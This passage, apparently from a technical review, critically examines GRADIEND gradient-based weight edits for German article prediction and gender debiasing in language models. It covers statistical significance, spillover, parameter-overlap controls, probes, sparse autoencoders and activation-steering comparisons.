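Drechsel and colleagues describe the scores as mostly unchanged, which is fair for GBERT and GermanGPT-2. In EuroBERT, however, three of the seven updates lowered the score by 0.9 to 1.3 points, more than the margins allow. The researchers did not run the benchmark on ModernGBERT or Llama because of the computation required, so there are no scores for the model in which the updates had the largest effects.

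### Tiny shifts with strong significance

A shift of 0.04 percentage points is very small. If GermanBERT filled 10,000 blanks by sampling articles from its probabilities, it would write "die" about four more times than before. The paper nevertheless marks this shift as significant at its strictest level (p < 0.001).

Small shifts are often statistically significant in these results. The seven updates, three "der" cells and six models give 126 shifts. Of these, 62 are below 0.1 points, and 58 of those 62 have p below 0.001.

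The p-values come from a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "before" and "after" many times and counts how often the shuffled labels produce a difference as large as the real one. With thousands of sentences in each cell, the test can detect a tiny shift if it goes in the same direction nearly everywhere. The null hypothesis that the update has no effect was never plausible, because the update changes every selected weight and so will alter almost every probability at least slightly. A large enough sample will reveal that change. A more useful comparison would be with a random direction of the same length, which would show how much untrained cells change when the update has nothing to do with articles.

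Drechsel and colleagues also report Cohen's d, which divides the average change by the typical spread of the values:

d = (mean after − mean before) / pooled standard deviation

Cohen's d depends heavily on how uniform the model's predictions were before the update. GermanBERT's shift of 0.04 points in the trained cell has a d of 0.30, conventionally a small to medium effect, which implies a spread of about 0.13 points (0.04 / 0.30). The probability of "die" is close to zero in almost all these sentences, so even a tiny shift is large relative to the spread. In neutral text the spread is several points, so a slightly larger shift has a d of only 0.01.

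Drechsel and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are "small by design", because they allowed only a 1 per cent loss in general quality. They add that a looser limit might reveal more generalization. It might also reveal more spillover, and it would make damage to the model harder to rule out.

### Why logits would be easier to compare

The same push can cause very different changes in probability, depending on how confident the model was. Suppose an update raises the logit of "die" by 1 and leaves every other logit alone. The odds of "die" then grow by a factor of e, or about 2.72, and its probability changes as follows:

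| Probability before | Probability after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.17 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 23.2% | 13.2 |
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 |

A small change in the logit changes the probability by roughly p(1 − p) times that amount, where p is the starting probability. This factor is largest when p is one half and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

EuroBERT's changes of 7.36 points in the masculine nominative and 0.48 in the feminine dative could therefore come from pushes of similar strength, if "der" had a lower starting probability in the masculine sentences, or from very different pushes. The published table doesn't include the starting probabilities, so readers can't tell which. Comparisons between models have the same problem. GermanBERT may have changed less than EuroBERT because the update was weaker or because GermanBERT's starting probabilities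 were higher.

The logit gap between the two articles avoids this. Drechsel and colleagues already had the probability of each article in every sentence, so they could have computed the gap, log P(die) − log P(der), without running the models again. GRADIEND learns from the gradient of this gap, so the gap is also the natural measure of whether an update has worked.

Logits, however, can change a lot without a noticeable effect on the model's output, as when a word's probability rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. Reporting both logits and probabilities would show how strongly the update acted in each cell and whether it made any practical difference.

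### How spillover arises in the toy model

The model with four weights shows how an update learned in one context can affect another. Its training context was x = (2, 0), which stands for a masculine nominative sentence, and the update raised "die" relative to "der". Now let x′ be the vector for some other context. Applying the same update changes the logit gap there by

α × |u(die) − u(der)|² × (x · x′)

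The middle term depends only on the two words and is again 2. The last term is large when the contexts are similar and zero when they have nothing in common.

Let x′ = (1.5, 0.5) stand for a feminine dative sentence, where "der" is also correct. Then x · x′ is 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 3, and a step of α = 0.1 moves the gap by 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6. For the feminine nominative context (0, 2), x · x′ is zero and nothing changes:

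| Context | Gap before | Gap after | P(die) before | P(die) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), trained | −2 | −1.2 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | −1 | −0.4 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The gap moves by 0.8 in the trained context and 0.6 in the untrained one. But the probability of "die" rises more in the untrained context, by 13 points compared with 11, because the model was less confident there. Someone looking only at probabilities would conclude that the update had worked better in the untrained context. This may explain some of the 13 updates where an untrained cell gained more.

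The update can affect sentences of any gender and case, not only masculine nominative ones, because the altered weights multiply every context vector the model produces. In this model, a context is unaffected only if its vector is at right angles to the training context vector.

#### Spillover in a model that follows the rules

Real contexts are unlikely to be so neatly separated, even in a model with perfect grammar. Suppose each of the twelve cells has a context vector with thirteen entries. The first entry is 1 in every cell and means that an article is missing. Each of the other twelve entries is 1 for a different cell and 0 for the rest. A model could always choose the right article using the cell's own entry, without memorizing which nouns appear with which words.

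For the masculine nominative, x · x is 2. For any two different cells, x · x′ is 1, because they share the first entry. An update learned only from masculine nominative sentences would therefore move the gap between "die" and "der" half as far in each of the other eleven cells as in the masculine nominative. The ideal GRADIEND decoder is slightly less selective because it averages over masculine and feminine nominative sentences, which strengthens what they have in common. It shifts the gap in the ten cells outside the transition by about 63 per cent of the trained shift.

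This shift would be easiest to see in cells that use "der". In "Ich sehe das Messer" (I see the knife), both "der" and "die" are very unlikely, so changing the gap between them has little effect on the output. In "Ich gebe der Katze Wasser" (I give the cat water), "der" starts with a high probability, which can fall a lot. A uniform push could therefore look like spillover to cells that share an article, which weakens the case for interpreting spillover as memorization.

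#### Predicting spillover in a real network

A similar formula holds for networks with many layers. If the step is small enough, a sentence's logit gap changes by approximately α times the dot product of the update direction and the gradient of that gap. Before applying any update, researchers could use this to predict how much the gap will change for each feminine dative sentence.

If the predictions held up, they would also help explain the spillover. The dot product is a sum over weights, so a researcher could split it by layer to see which layers the overlap between two cells comes from. Overlap mostly in the last layers would suggest that it comes from the two words themselves, since the backward signal there depends mainly on their output vectors. Overlap in earlier layers would suggest that the model processes the two contexts similarly.

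### Rewriting models to reduce bias

Drechsel and Herbold originally developed this step to make models less biased. They tried 15 values of h and 16 of α, and scored each combination on general prediction quality, on how evenly the model divided probability between the two groups, and on whether both groups kept a reasonable share. They then ranked each method from 0 to 1 on two standard tests of gender bias across seven models, with higher values meaning less bias. The GRADIEND versions averaged 0.46 and the original models 0.17. INLP, an older method that removes gender information from a model's internal vectors, reached 0.67 alone and 0.88 combined with GRADIEND. Versions that they had deliberately made more female- or male-biased scored 0.36 and 0.32. These scores are also better than the originals', which casts some doubt on the tests. The results for race and religion were weaker.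 The GRADIEND version that ranked best for race lowered a separate language modeling score by more than five points, and Drechsel and Herbold recommend stricter control of the training data before anyone uses the method to rewrite a model.

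## Which parameters the directions share

Another way to compare two update directions, without applying either, is to check whether their largest entries belong to the same weights. Suppose one direction changes gender, another changes case, and both swap "der" and "die". If their largest entries belong to the same weights, the model may encode the swap as a substitution between two words rather than as a change in gender or case.

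Drechsel and colleagues made this comparison for all 19 transitions in each of the six models:

1. Take the decoder vector v.
2. Rank the weights by the absolute size of their entries.
3. Keep the 1,000 weights at the top of the list.
4. Count the weights that two directions have in common and divide by 1,000.

If two lists share 734 weights, the top-k overlap is 73.4 per cent, with k = 1,000. For each pair of articles, the researchers reported the highest overlap between any two directions:

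| Articles | Pairs of directions | GermanBERT | Llama | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| der, die | 10 | 73.4 | 91.7 | 84.0 |
| der, dem | 3 | 80.2 | 91.5 | 82.3 |
| der, des | 3 | 92.1 | 82.1 | 89.9 |
| das, die | 1 | 63.5 | 88.1 | 75.6 |
| das, dem | 1 | 56.3 | 83.6 | 76.0 |
| das, des | 1 | 73.5 | 85.3 | 75.1 |
| dem, des | 1 | 78.5 | 87.2 | 80.4 |
| Control group | 6 | 27.4 | 48.2 | 38.9 |

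The published table swaps the values for "der"–"dem" and "der"–"des", but the paper's Venn diagrams support the order given here.

The means for the article pairs are between 75 and 90 per cent, about twice the control value. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that transitions between the same two articles rely on a shared set of parameters rather than a separate mechanism for each transition.

### The control group

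The control group uses four cells that each have a different article:

| | Accusative | Dative |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine | die | der |
| Neuter | das | dem |

Its four directions are the sides of this square. The top side swaps "die" and "der", and the bottom side swaps "das" and "dem", so they have no article in common. Neither do the left and right sides. But the top and left sides meet at "die", so they share that article and a whole dataset of sentences. Four of the six possible pairs meet at a corner like this.

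Drechsel and colleagues describe the control as having disjoint articles, which is true of the four cells but only of two pairs of directions. In every model, the highest control overlap comes from a pair that meets at a corner. The counts in the Venn diagrams give the overlaps for the two pairs without a common word:

| Model | No common word | Highest with a common word |
|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 19.2 and 24.2 | 27.4 |
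| GBERT | 22.7 and 26.6 | 27.5 |
| ModernGBERT | 20.3 and 23.8 | 27.5 |
| EuroBERT | 44.3 and 48.2 | 51.2 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 28.0 and 34.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama | 34.9 and 37.9 | 48.2 |

Directions with no word in common average about 30 per cent, so a stricter control would have made the contrast with the article pairs somewhat larger than published.

### Why even unrelated directions overlap

Directions with no article in common still share many weights. Two lists of k weights drawn at random from n weights share k²/n weights on average. For GermanBERT, that is 1,000² / 109.1 million, or about 0.01 weights. The lowest control overlap in GermanBERT is 192 weights, roughly 20,000 times as many. All four control lists share 26 weights in GermanBERT and 256 in EuroBERT.

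One likely reason is that some weights have large gradients whatever the target word is. Gradients are sums of outer products of input vectors and backward signals, so if a few entries of each are always much larger than the rest, the largest gradients will occur where those entries meet. In an invented example, 32 large input entries and 32 large backward entries meet at 1,024 weights. Two directions that share half of the large entries on each side would have 16 × 16 = 256 of these weights in common, or 25 per cent. An overlap like GermanBERT's could therefore arise without any shared grammar.

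All of the directions also come from sentences with a missing article, usually just before a noun. The model has to recognize that an article belongs there before it can choose between any two articles, so weights that help it recognize this could rank high in every list.

The articles' own word vectors probably explain less of the overlap. If Drechsel and colleagues included the shared table of word vectors among the selected weights, the rows for the two competing articles would receive gradients directly. But if those rows filled most of the top thousand, control directions with one article in common should overlap far more than those with none. In GermanBERT, directions with a common article share 26 to 27 per cent of their top thousand weights, compared with 19 and 24 per cent for those without one.

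### The same words with different grammar

A group with ten pairs of directions is more likely to have a high maximum than a group with one. The maximum also comes from the most similar pair, which is usually not the pair that best tests the hypotheses. For example, GermanBERT's 92.1 per cent for "der" and "des" comes from two gender changes in the genitive. Both directions use the feminine genitive sentences, one with the masculine genitive and the other with the neuter. spaCy confused the masculine and neuter genitive more often than any other cells, so the two directions were partly trained on the same kind of sentence there too.

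A better test compares a change of gender with a change of case between the same two words. The "der"–"die" group has one direction for gender and four for case, and the Venn diagram for GermanBERT contains enough information to work out all ten overlaps:

| | Directions share a cell | Directions share no cell |
|---|---|---|
| Both change case | 65.2 to 73.4 | 54.6 and 62.1 |
| One changes gender, the other case | 45.8 and 48.2 | 35.8 and 38.3 |

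The lowest value, 35.8 per cent, is the overlap between the masculine–feminine change in the nominative and the accusative–dative change in the feminine. These changes involve the same two words but share no training sentences with a real contrast. Their overlap is 12 to 17 points above that of control directions with no common word, so sharing words makes directions more alike, though not as close to identical as the published maximum of 73.4 per cent might suggest.

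Among the pairs in the table that share no cell, the overlap is 55 or more when both directions change case, but below 40 when one changes gender. The words can't explain this drop, because all ten pairs involve "der" and "die". It could mean that GermanBERT treats gender and case partly separately, but it could also come from the nouns. The four case directions are trained only on sentences with feminine nouns, while the gender direction is also trained on sentences with masculine ones, so a model that had memorized which article goes with which noun would show a similar drop.

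The results for Llama are quite different, with all ten "der"–"die" overlaps between 86.0 and 91.7 per cent. For the pairs "der"–"dem" and "der"–"des", a gender direction and a case direction share 75 to 86 per cent of their top weights in Llama, compared with 45 to 50 in GermanBERT. If a high overlap is evidence of memorization, Llama memorizes more than GermanBERT, contrary to Drechsel and colleagues' suggestion that larger models may memorize less. The added article classifier may be responsible for the high overlaps, since every gradient in Llama passes through it. GermanGPT-2 needed the same kind of classifier, and its overlaps for the same gender–case comparisons, 65 to 82 per cent, are also well above GermanBERT's.

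In GBERT, one of the five "der"–"die" directions shares only 17 to 25 per cent of its top weights with each of the other four, which is no more than the control directions share with each other. The published figure for the group, 77.4 per cent, doesn't show this outlier because it is a maximum. Either that transition works differently in GBERT, or its training run reached an unusual solution.

Comparing successful training runs of the same transition would help to tell these apart, but Drechsel and colleagues don't report how much such runs overlap. Their overlap would be a natural ceiling for the overlap between different transitions. If two runs of the same transition shared only 75 per cent of their top weights, then 73 per cent between different transitions would be almost as high as possible. If they shared 98 per cent, the same 73 per cent would leave room for real differences.

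### How the result depends on k

The choice of 1,000 is somewhat arbitrary, so Drechsel and colleagues repeated the comparison with lists of many lengths. The curves differ between models, but many have three stages:

- With short lists, the overlap is fairly high and stable.
- With longer lists, it often falls, because the lists take in weights whose ranks vary more between directions.
- With very long lists, it rises towards 100 per cent, because both lists contain nearly every weight.

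The last stage is due to chance overlap, not to anything about German. Two lists of k parameters chosen at random from GermanBERT would share 0.001 per cent of their entries at k = 1,000, 0.9 per cent at one million and 46 per cent at 50 million.

Drechsel and colleagues chose k = 1,000 because it falls in the first stage for most models and article pairs. They also report that the article pairs stay above the control group at every k up to 10,000. GBERT is an exception even at k = 1,000, because one of its directions overlaps so little with the others. For most other comparisons, the gap is wide enough that a similar k would probably lead to the same conclusion.

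### What the measure leaves out

Ranking entries by absolute size ignores their signs, which can hide differences between vectors. In the model with four weights, for example, the ideal decoder vector v is (−1, −1, 1, 1) and the full-sized bias vector c is (−1, 1, 1, −1). These vectors have opposite effects in the feminine context, but ranking by size cannot distinguish them because every entry has size 1.

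Cosine similarity multiplies matching entries, adds the products and divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so pairs with opposite signs lower the result. For v and c, the products are 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the cosine is 0. Cosine similarity also uses every weight, whereas the top thousand make up about 0.001 per cent of GermanBERT's weights. The published overlaps don't show how much of an update's total length lies in those thousand entries, or whether applying them alone would still change which article the model predicts.

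Before computing a cosine, a researcher has to choose the sign of each direction so that both favour the same word, for instance "die". With 109 million weights, the cosine between two random directions typically has a size of about 1 / √(109 million), or 0.0001, so even a cosine of 0.01 would be far above chance. The control directions would again be a more useful baseline than random ones.

In the September comparison, Drechsel and Herbold used cosine similarity to compare trained decoder directions with the contrastive mean, with random directions as a baseline. The two were substantially more alike than random directions in nearly every case, although the similarity was generally lower for parameter gradients than for activations and their gradients. This fits the calculation in which an ideal decoder vector is a signed average, but it also means that decoder vectors learned in real training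 differ from that average. The GRADIEND package can compute cosine similarity from stored directions, so it could be added to the German results without new training.

The result also depends on which vector is ranked. aieng-lab's *Tutorial* explains that the package ranks the entries of v by default but can also rank the encoder's weights or the decoder's bias c. Ranking by v favours the part of the update that directions for the same two words are most likely to share, whereas c should contain more of what distinguishes their contexts, including gender. In the idealized calculation, identity pairs shrink all the entries of c equally, so ranking by c would still be usable.

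### A control that changes the words

Directions for the same two articles share their output words, and the existing control changes the words and the grammar together. A control that kept the gender and case but used other words could separate the effects of words and grammar.

German has a convenient set in "dieser" (this), which takes nearly the same endings as "der". "Dieser Löffel" (this spoon) is masculine nominative, "diese Gabel" (this fork) is feminine nominative, and "dieser" is also the feminine dative form, as in "Ich gebe dieser Katze Wasser" (I give this cat water). A researcher could learn directions for "dieser" and "diese" and compare them with the "der"–"die" direction for masculine and feminine in the nominative:

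| Direction to compare | In common with the "der"–"die" gender direction |
|---|---|
| "dieser"–"diese", masculine–feminine in the nominative | The grammar |
| "der"–"die", accusative–dative in the feminine | The words |
| "dieser"–"diese", accusative–dative in the feminine | Neither |

The overlap should be higher in the first row than in the second if the model handles gender in the same way for all determiners, and higher in the second if the top weights mainly concern the words "der" and "die". The third row measures the overlap that any two directions of this kind share, and subtracting it from the other rows would remove most of that shared part.

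The existing sentences could be reused, because sentences such as "Der Löffel ist sauber" (the spoon is clean) remain grammatical when "dieser" replaces "der". But the two sets of directions should be trained on different sentences, and preferably different nouns, because identical contexts alone could make them overlap. For GermanGPT-2 and Llama, the extra classifier would also have to be retrained, since it can choose only among the six definite articles.

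"Dieser" and "der" are still related words with the same ending, so a model may give them similar vectors. A high overlap in the first row would be more convincing if it also held for "ein" and "eine" (a), which look less like "der" and "die".

### Forty-five directions in one model

In the software paper, Drechsel and Herbold made a much broader comparison. They computed the overlap of the top 1,000 weights for every pair of the 45 directions in multilingual BERT that they also used for cross-encoding. They averaged over three successful training runs, so the result depends less on any single run than the German study's does.

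Of the 45 directions, those on the same topic tended to share more weights. Among the German directions, those for the same two articles overlapped more than the others. Overlap between topics was generally lower, but race and religion overlapped more than most pairs of topics.

The lower overlap between topics suggests that the high overlaps in the German study are not typical of all directions. But many of the blocks could come from shared target words. The directions for "I" against "we" and "I" against "they" have "I" in common, and any two of the three race directions share one group. The race and religion directions don't share target words. They may overlap because the model associates certain groups with certain religions, or because both sets of words are capitalized names for groups of people and appear in similar sentences.

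Like cross-encoding, this comparison had no null controls, and a direction for "und" (and) against "oder" (or) could serve as one here too.

### From a count to a location

A weight's location in the network is given by its layer, its matrix, and its row and column in that matrix. The software must identify the weights in each list to calculate the overlap, but neither the German study nor the software paper reports which layers hold the top weights, or whether they belong to the attention matrices, the feed-forward matrices or the word vectors. The overlap would be the same whether two directions shared 800 weights in the first layer or 800 in the last.

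The number of neurons involved is also unknown. Drechsel and colleagues counted weights, which are the connections between neurons, although their abstract refers to overlap among the "most affected neurons". A thousand weights could connect about 64 neurons, as in the example with 32 large entries on each side, or many more.

As with spillover, breaking the overlap down by layer would help show whether it comes from the two competing words or from how the model processes the sentence. The control directions would need the same breakdown, because some layers may have large gradients for every word the model predicts.

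## How update directions compare with activation probes

Most research on grammar inside language models examines activations instead of weights, and its standard tool is the probe. A simple probe for German case takes the activations at one word, which might be a list of 768 numbers. For each case, it multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. If the probe identifies the correct case in new sentences, the activations contain information about case.

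### What a probe's accuracy can come from

That information may be no more than the word itself. Suppose a probe reads the activations at the article, and these reveal only which of the six articles is there. If all twelve cells are equally common, the best possible guesses are right this often:

| Article | Cells | Case guessed correctly | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| der | 3 | 1 | 2 |
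| die | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| das | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| dem | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| des | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| den | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 12 | 8 | 9 |

Guessing from the article alone gives 67 per cent accuracy on case and 75 per cent on gender, compared with 25 and 33 per cent for random guessing. A probe that has access to the article must therefore exceed 67 per cent on case and 75 per cent on gender before its accuracy is evidence that it uses any other information.

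A probe can also learn the task itself instead of relying on what the model has learned. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, which give the probe arbitrary labels. For German gender, a researcher could randomly assign each noun A, B or C, train the same kind of probe to predict the letter, and test it on new sentences with the same nouns. The language model can't have learned these letters, so any accuracy above chance comes from the probe memorizing each noun's letter. If this probe does almost as well as the one trained on real genders, the gender probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the model represents gender.

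This check matters more for gender than for most features, because real gender is also a fixed label for each noun. Testing the probe on nouns that were not in its training data would help, since it couldn't rely on memorized noun-gender pairs.

Even if a probe passes these checks, the model may not use the information the probe detects. Drechsel and colleagues cite Belinkov's 2022 review of probing for this point.

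A poor probe score is ambiguous too. Drechsel and colleagues, describing multilingual probing by Acs and colleagues (2022), report that probes often recover case, gender and number, but that success varies a lot between languages and features. German case is one of the difficult features. German nouns mostly look the same in every case (the genitive "des Hundes", of the dog, is an exception), so the article carries much of the information, and its form also depends on gender. A probe may fail because the sentence gives few clear signs of case, even if the model handles case well.

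Drechsel and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Gonen and colleagues that, in languages with grammatical gender, nouns of the same gender have more similar vectors. We would expect this similarity whether a model follows grammatical rules or has only learned which nouns appear next to which articles.

### Changing activations

Changing a model's activations tests whether the model uses a feature. In "The key to the cabinets is rusty", for example, one could replace the activations at "key" with those the model computes for "keys", and check whether "are" becomes more likely relative to "is". The 2021 interventions by Finlayson and colleagues tested this kind of subject-verb agreement. Drechsel and colleagues also cite Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), who found that the components responsible for agreement are organized very similarly across languages.

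These experiments begin with a feature that somebody has chosen. A sparse autoencoder begins without one. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and approximates each activation vector a as a sum of a few of them:

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The d's are the dictionary vectors, and for any one word nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers look for an entry whose f is high when, for example, a word is plural. They can then add more of the matching d to the activations and see whether the model's predictions shift toward plural forms.

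According to Drechsel and colleagues, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) used this approach to find entries for number, gender and tense that serve several languages. Drechsel and colleagues also describe LinguaLens, a 2025 project by Jing and colleagues, which combined sparse-autoencoder features with contrasting examples and interventions to find and manipulate mechanisms for a range of linguistic phenomena.

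Such results suggest that a model can have a reusable direction for a grammatical concept. This is compatible with the spillover in the German experiments, because a model could have a direction for "feminine" and still predict some articles by association with nearby words.

A dictionary may also lack the feature a researcher wants. In the September comparison, Drechsel and Herbold mention two known problems. In feature splitting, several narrow entries divide one broad concept. In feature absorption, a general entry misses some cases because more specific entries cover them. A dictionary could have one entry for "der" and another for recipients, but none for the feminine dative.

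### Three signals and two ways to combine them

Comparing an activation method with GRADIEND directly would not explain why one does better. They start from different information, turn it into a direction differently, and apply that direction in different places. Drechsel and Herbold therefore varied the first two separately. They used three signals, which for a contrast between "she" and "he" are:

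- Activation values are the model's internal vectors at the pronoun, once with "she" in the text and once with "he".
- Activation gradients measure how the loss for "she" or "he" would change if the internal vector just before the pronoun changed slightly.
- Parameter gradients are the gradients for the weights that GRADIEND uses.

The internal vectors come from the residual stream, the running result that each layer of the network reads and adds to. From each signal, the researchers built a direction in two ways, by taking the contrastive mean and by training an encoder and decoder like GRADIEND's. This gives six methods:

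| Signal | Contrastive mean | Encoder and decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Activation values | CAA | ACTIEND |
| Activation gradients | CAGA | AGIEND |
| Parameter gradients | CGA | GRADIEND |

The CAA (contrastive activation addition) and GRADIEND methods already existed, and the other four were new. For the first two rows of the table, a researcher adds the directions to the activations at every position before the target word, each time the model runs. For the last row, the researcher adds the directions to the weights, so the change lasts.

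The middle row makes the comparison informative because activation gradients use the same kind of information as GRADIEND without changing the weights. If they do as well as parameter gradients, the advantage comes from using gradients, and editing the weights isn't necessary.

Drechsel and Herbold tested the six methods on ten left-to-right models of 70 million to 9 billion parameters, including Pythia-70M, GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B. They added ready-made sparse autoencoders as a reference. The 15 tasks cover social groups and emotion, facts about cities, the language of a text, the number and person of English pronouns, and small puzzles such as looking up which colour goes with a key.

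Ten tasks have natural examples of two contrasting classes, such as singular and plural, so the method can learn to tell one from the other. The remaining five have natural examples of only one class, so the method learns to tell that class from anything else. The researchers call the first design pairwise and the second one-sided, and they ran the first ten tasks both ways.

### How the scores work

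The detection score combines up to four measurements for each class. Two of them are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen example of the class gets a higher feature score than a randomly chosen example from outside it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other two are specificities, the share of outside examples that fall on the correct side of a threshold chosen on separate data. Each measurement is made once against neutral text and once against the most confusable rival class, and the detection score is the lowest of the four:

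detection = min(AUROC neutral, AUROC rival, specificity neutral, specificity rival)

A feature for plural pronouns with values of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.62 would score 0.62, the lowest of the four. A feature that confuses "we" with "I" therefore scores low even if it separates pronouns from ordinary text perfectly.

The intervention score is an average change in probability. For "she", it takes the increase in the probability of "she" when the intervention pushes towards it, and the decrease when the intervention pushes away:

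intervention = (increase + decrease) / 2

The pairwise design measures how much the probability of "she" rises in sentences where "he" is correct and how much it falls in sentences where "she" is correct. If it rises from 2 to 10 per cent in the first group and falls from 60 to 48 per cent in the second, the changes are 8 and 12 points, and the score is their average, 0.10.

The researchers chose the strength of each push much as in the German study, again letting the language modeling score fall by at most 1 per cent. The score is 1 / (1 + average loss per token). A model with an average loss of 3 scores 0.25, and the limit lets its loss rise to about 3.04.

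The intervention score has the same weakness as the German measurements because it uses probabilities. A probability can't fall by more than its starting value, so a task with many plausible answers tends to give low scores whatever the method. It is therefore safer to compare methods on the same task than to compare scores across tasks.

### Values detect, gradients intervene

The contrastive mean of activation values was best for detecting features, while gradient methods were best for intervening on them, with the contrastive mean of parameter gradients the most effective. The contrastive mean of activation gradients was about twice as effective for intervention as the mean of activation values, so much of the advantage of gradients is available without changing the weights.

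Drechsel and Herbold list scores for five models and eight tasks in an appendix. On average across these scores, the activation-value mean moved the target probability by 5.5 percentage points, the activation-gradient mean by 12.5 and the parameter-gradient mean by 14.1.

In a statistical comparison of matched results, the parameter-gradient mean had a clear lead only in the one-sided design. In the pairwise design, the researchers could not distinguish it from GRADIEND or the activation-gradient mean.

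The direction that best distinguishes two words need not be the one that most changes the model's output, as an invented example shows. Suppose an internal vector has two entries, and the logit gap between "she" and "he" increases one-for-one with the first and doesn't depend on the second. Suppose also that the vector after "she" differs from the vector after "he" by (0.2, 2). The second entry makes the two words easy to tell apart, so it dominates the activation-value direction. But moving the vector one unit along that direction changes the gap by only about 0.1. The gradient of the gap is (1, 0), so moving one unit along it changes the gap by 1.

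Training an encoder and decoder generally worsened detection. It usually did not improve intervention for gradients, but it typically made intervention stronger for activation values. The training settings may have put GRADIEND and related methods at a disadvantage, and better settings for each task could narrow the gap. Drechsel and Herbold chose the learning rates for GRADIEND and its activation-value counterpart on the gender task alone and used them for all 15 tasks. They also trained GRADIEND for 500 steps, a tenth as many as in the German study.

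### Pronoun number and person

Two of the tasks concern grammar. The number task sorts pronouns into singular and plural, and the person task sorts them into first, second and third. The table gives pairwise results for the six smallest models, from Pythia-70M to Gemma-3-4B, as simple averages of the published scores multiplied by 100:

| Method | Number, detection | Number, intervention | Person, intervention |
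|---|---|---|---|
| Activation values, mean | 99.8 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Activation values, encoder and decoder | 76.8 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Activation gradients, mean | 92.7 | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| Activation gradients, encoder and decoder | 70.7 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Parameter gradients, mean | 95.0 | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| GRADIEND | 91.9 | 8.3 | 16.2 |

The results for detecting grammatical person follow a similar pattern. The activation-value mean averages 99, GRADIEND 95, the parameter-gradient mean 90 and the activation-gradient mean 88. The encoder–decoder methods for activations are less reliable. For example, the activation-gradient version scored 98 for Gemma-2-2B but 25 for Gemma-3-4B.

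On these two tasks, GRADIEND intervened more strongly than the simple mean of the same gradients, although the mean was stronger overall. Much of GRADIEND's lead on person comes from Gemma-3-4B, where it scored 38.5. Without that model, its average falls to 11.7. It also fails on some models, such as the larger Mistral-7B, where it scored 0.7 on pronoun number, compared with 5.8 for the parameter-gradient mean.

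All the effects on number are modest. The activation-value mean distinguishes singular from plural almost perfectly but changes the probability of the right kind of pronoun by less than 3 points. A researcher who judged the direction only by how well it detects number would greatly overestimate its effect on pronoun choice.

#### A trained probe on the same task

The main comparison has no trained probe, but the appendix with five models and eight tasks includes a logistic regression on activation values. Drechsel and Herbold also used its learned weights as a direction to add to the activations. For pronoun number, the probe scored 100 on detection in all five models. Its intervention scores ranged from 0.6 to 3.3 and averaged 1.7, lower than the average for any of the six methods in the table over the same models.

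These measurements illustrate Belinkov's point. The activations contain enough information to identify the pronoun's grammatical number, but the direction that identifies it best barely affects which pronoun the model produces. The probe is trained to find a direction that separates the two classes, whether or not that direction changes the output.

The same appendix includes ReFT-r1, which learns a change to activations by training the model to produce the target word. Its intervention score on pronoun number averaged 7.7, the highest of any method scored on all five models, though its detection score averaged only 74. The 7.7 isn't directly comparable with the pairwise scores, because ReFT-r1 used the one-sided design. In that design, it averaged 8.0 for intervention on the four smaller models, compared with 5.5 for the parameter-gradient mean. ReFT-r1 leaves the original weights unchanged,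 so for this grammatical task too, a strong intervention doesn't require editing them.

Activation values work well for detection and parameter gradients for intervention, so Drechsel and Herbold also tried a hybrid that encodes activation values and decodes parameter gradients. On pronoun number, the hybrid scored 98.8 for detection and 14.0 for intervention on Gemma-2-2B, but 63.5 and 1.2 on GPT-2.

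### The word has to be in the text

The detectors may score well simply by recognizing the target word. Activation values can be contrasted only once that word is in the text, so Drechsel and Herbold measured them at the pronoun itself. A lookup table that lists "I" as singular and "we" as plural would pass the number task without any information about the sentence.

Gradients have a version of the same problem, as in the German encoder results, because the target word enters through the loss. But a gradient describes the state just before the model predicts a word, which is also where an intervention has to act. The researchers take an activation-value direction from the state after that word is chosen, then apply it to earlier positions.

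This positional asymmetry could explain why interventions based on activation values work poorly. Drechsel and Herbold tested this with the sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries don't depend on any contrast. They selected the relevant dictionary entry once from activations at the target word and once from activations just before it. Selecting from the earlier position lowered detection in all ten models and raised the average intervention score from 0.050 to 0.075. The gain was pronounced in Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and absent in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Mistral-7B. The higher average was still far below the gradient methods' scores, and the researchers conclude that position explains only part of those methods' advantage.

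Using more dictionary entries for one feature made less difference. With up to 128 entries, chosen on validation data, both scores changed only modestly.

For pronoun number in Qwen-3.5-2B, the full results list a detection score of 92.4 and an intervention score of 1.5 for the sparse autoencoder, but the appendix with the trained probe lists 65.4 and 2.9. The appendix scores would be consistent with a dictionary entry selected at a position before the target word.

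The check is also indirect, because it replaces the activation-value mean with a different method. Activations before the blank are identical only when the two words complete the same sentence. A researcher could average them over sentences where "she" is correct and subtract the average over sentences where "he" is correct. These averages should differ, because in sentences like "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", the name comes before the blank. The resulting direction would also reflect other differences between the two sets of sentences, but it would describe the right position and could not rely on the pronoun.

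For German articles, this kind of average would be easy to compute in a masked model, because the model has access to the noun at the blank. One could also fill the blanks with "der" in both masculine nominative and feminine dative sentences and compare the activations at that word. A probe that distinguished these two combinations of gender and case could not be relying on the article, although it might still have memorized the nouns.

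#### What a successful intervention follows

A strong intervention can also depend on particular words. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* with multiple-choice questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in some setting. They built activation-value directions from questions where A meant taboo, B meant normal and C meant expected, then gave the letters new meanings without changing the directions.

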